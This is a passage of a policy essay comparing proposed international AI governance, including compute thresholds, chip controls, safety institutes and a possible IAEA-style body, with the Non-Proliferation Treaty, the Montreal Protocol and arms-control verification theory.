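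A club led by the United States would also have to convince China that it wasn't just a way to preserve the American lead. Hatz cites Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. A benefit-sharing scheme might attract countries without leading AI companies much sooner than it attracted China.

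### A technical body with its own funding

The International Atomic Energy Agency gets regular contributions from its members and has its own inspectors. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels are much smaller, but the treaty requires the parties to use the panels' reports at least every four years. An AI body could borrow from both by testing models, checking declared data centres and reporting on a fixed schedule.

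The British and American safety institutes already do some of the testing, and the international network lets them compare methods. But the institutes depend on national budgets, and the network has no inspectors. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the nuclear agency's combination of inspections and technical assistance. Assistance would be easier to start than inspections, which would need the consent of the United States and China. A new body could train testers and pay for secure computers in countries that can't afford their own institutes, which would give those countries a reason to support it.

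Many researchers doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work. Among the 43 works Hatz reviewed, common objections are that the nuclear agency struggles to enforce its rules, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that AI changes faster than an international body can respond. Private companies also lead AI development, and governments don't agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Several of the works therefore propose combining functions from different organisations. A body that only tested models and published the results would avoid some of these objections, but it couldn't verify a limit on training.

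### Is AI in the "dead zone" for arms control?

An inspector has to see enough to catch cheating without learning unrelated secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties of a technology determine how hard this is. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, because inspectors need closer access when the two look alike. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Close access to a widely used technology exposes more secrets, so governments are more likely to refuse it.

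They tested this on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects | Warships, artillery: agreements possible with limited inspection |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements possible with close inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: the "dead zone" |

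A technology can become easier to monitor over time, as long-range missiles did. In 1964 a proposed freeze on them failed, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspectors at both, and the Soviet Union refused. A few years later the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still took off from large, well-known launch centres. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the two countries agreed on limits in the 1970s without inspections.

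Satellites moved the other way, because by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Satellites also had many military and commercial uses by then. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

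Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone" and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges", because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and inspectors who read the code could learn about other weapons and products. They suggest regulating how countries use AI instead of which systems they have, though other countries could then respond only after the damage was done.

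This argument is convincing for a ban on military AI, but less so for a limit on large training runs. If the limit covers every run above 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors don't need to know whether the model is for a hospital or an air force, though they still have to tell training from ordinary use, because the same chips do both.

Although AI is used almost everywhere, the largest training runs take place at relatively few sites. But those sites contain very valuable secrets, including model weights and customers' data. Chip meters could help by reporting how much computation took place without revealing the code. Until they exist, governments would have to choose between weak checks and inspections they probably wouldn't accept.

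There is also little evidence about how a treaty on chips would work. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors because they aren't weapons by themselves. Most of the excluded technologies are widely used and no agreement limits them, which seems to fit the theory but is weak evidence about whether inspections would work, because, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, governments had little to gain from limiting those technologies.

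Chemical weapons are a more hopeful precedent for AI. Chemicals have many civilian uses, but chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, and governments agreed to inspections that protected companies' trade secrets. A similar compromise on AI would get harder as armed forces use AI for more tasks.

### How AI differs from bombs and CFCs

Treaty bodies usually take years to change a rule, and even the Montreal Protocol's fast London adjustment took more than eight months to become binding. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls by about half in that time. A limit that was sensible when a treaty body set it could therefore be badly out of date when it took effect.

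CFCs also had substitutes, so refrigerators could keep food cold using a different chemical. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists identifiable alternatives among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success, along with scientific agreement and fair economic arrangements. With AI, the ability that creates the danger is often the one customers are paying for. A model that finds security flaws to fix them can also find them for an attacker. Better safeguards may partly separate the two uses, but they don't remove the dangerous ability the way a new refrigerant removes CFCs.

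Model theft is also harder to detect than plutonium theft, because stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the stock that inspectors can find, while copying a model leaves the original file in place. The copy can fit on a portable drive. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each.

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so rivalry between the leading countries sets AI apart less than it seems to. But that treaty mostly restricted other countries. A limit on the most advanced AI would restrict the United States and China, which makes it more like the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty or New START, both of which have ended.

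People who favour compute controls reply that inspectors can still count chips and data centres. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's argument that checking an AI treaty could become no harder than checking nuclear treaties, provided governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Someone who steals a model still needs chips to train its successor or run millions of copies. Large data centres take months to build, and infrared cameras can detect their heat. These are good reasons to think a treaty could slow the next generation of models, though it could do little about models that people have already copied.

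Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on different grounds, arguing that it gives researchers useful concepts, helps them learn from past failures and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if AI and nuclear weapons are very different. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning about any plan that locks in one country's lead. But this defence doesn't justify expecting an AI agreement to last as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would be reasonable only if the two cases were similar in the ways that helped the treaty last.

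### The treaties at the same age

The table sets the AI levers beside the two treaties at about the same age.

| Measure | Date of comparison | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spring 1974, four years after entry into force | France and China outside; Japan, Italy and West Germany signed but not yet ratified; India about to test |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1991, four years after adoption | CFC phase-out replaces the 50% cut; fund in operation; China in, India still outside |
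| US chip controls | October 2026, four years old | Several gaps closed, but H200 sales to China open to approval |
| Compute thresholds | Late 2026, about three years after governments chose the numbers | American order repealed after 15 months; European number unchanged and now enforceable |
| Safety frameworks | September 2026, three years after the first | Required by law in California; Anthropic's general promise to pause gone |
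| Safety institutes | November 2026, three years old | British institute larger; American centre no longer publishing evaluations |

In 1974, four years after it took effect, the Non-Proliferation Treaty looked weak. Several industrial countries that could have built a bomb hadn't ratified it, and India's nuclear test that May led many people to expect more nuclear powers. The surviving AI governance measures don't look unusually fragile by comparison, though the Montreal Protocol was doing far better than any of them at the same age.

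The American threshold and Anthropic's promise to pause were both gone within three years. Neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Montreal Protocol had lost a member or dropped a central obligation by that age. The AI measures have started worse than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose main problem at that stage was that too few important countries had joined.

Early success doesn't predict much either. The two superpowers tightened the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and destroyed all the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty within four years of signing each one, but both treaties later collapsed.

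An AI rule that lasts four years has to cope with more technical change than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in its first four years, from 1970 to 1974. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest training runs become 256 times bigger in that time.

### Should the first AI rules last?

A long-lasting rule can do decades of harm if it was wrong from the start. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments are bad at predicting technology and that regulations are hard to change once they exist. Its example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to settle disputes over copying music at home. The act required digital recorders to block copies of copies, but personal computers soon made it mostly irrelevant. In 1999 a US court ruled that it didn't cover an early MP3 player.

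Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and spend generously on experts, secure testing and access to information. Building this capacity takes years, so they think governments shouldn't wait until the danger is obvious. They would accept a policy with a 95% chance of wasting its money for a 5% chance of improving the outcome. Few governments spend this freely. The House bill for the American AI centre would authorise only $20 million a year.

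Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that early rules create opponents before supporters, because their burdens are immediate while their benefits come later and are hard to see. Leicht thought advocates might have done better to concentrate on safety institutes, which had met less resistance. Events since have partly contradicted this. The American centre lost influence, while the European threshold is now backed by enforcement powers and California passed a law after its first attempt failed. But Leicht also wanted governments to protect the institutes in law, which Congress still hasn't done. Leicht was also right that opponents of the early bills would organise.

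LawAI (2026), the research institute where Winter and Bullock work, describes an "automatability trigger", which would let legislators pass a law now but delay its effects until AI tools could handle compliance cheaply. In one example, a tool would have to identify the models covered by the law with error rates of at most 1%, at a cost of no more than $10,000 per model. This would spare small companies an expensive rule. But the commerce secretary would decide when the tool was good enough, and LawAI concedes that a secretary who disliked the law could delay the decision.

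Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* assumes that a future government will probably be hostile. An AI law should still do some good if officials stop cooperating, just as an aircraft should be able to land after losing an engine. Under a proposed whistleblower law, for example, an AI company employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department. If the department hadn't decided within 180 days, the employee could go to a federal court, so the department couldn't block the case by failing to act.

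The essay also suggests giving Congress its own technical experts again. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 but stopped funding it in 1995, so expertise outside the executive branch can also be cut. The essay acknowledges that spreading authority can slow down a government that wants to act quickly and well.

These proposals are partly compatible with lasting rules, because governments can make a procedure hard to abolish while leaving its numbers, tests and definitions easy to change. If the 1992 recording law had let an agency update the list of devices, it might have worked better for computers. Governments could likewise commit to testing advanced AI regularly for twenty years without deciding now which tests to use in 2046.

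The power to revise a rule isn't enough if the people who hold it do nothing, as has happened with the Commission's threshold. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rules built into AI chips expire unless members renew or replace them. Members would then have a deadline, and if they failed to agree, the chips would fall back on a basic set of rules. The same idea could work in an ordinary law before anyone builds such chips. Every two years, a threshold could change to a number chosen in advance unless the regulator published a reason to keep the current one.
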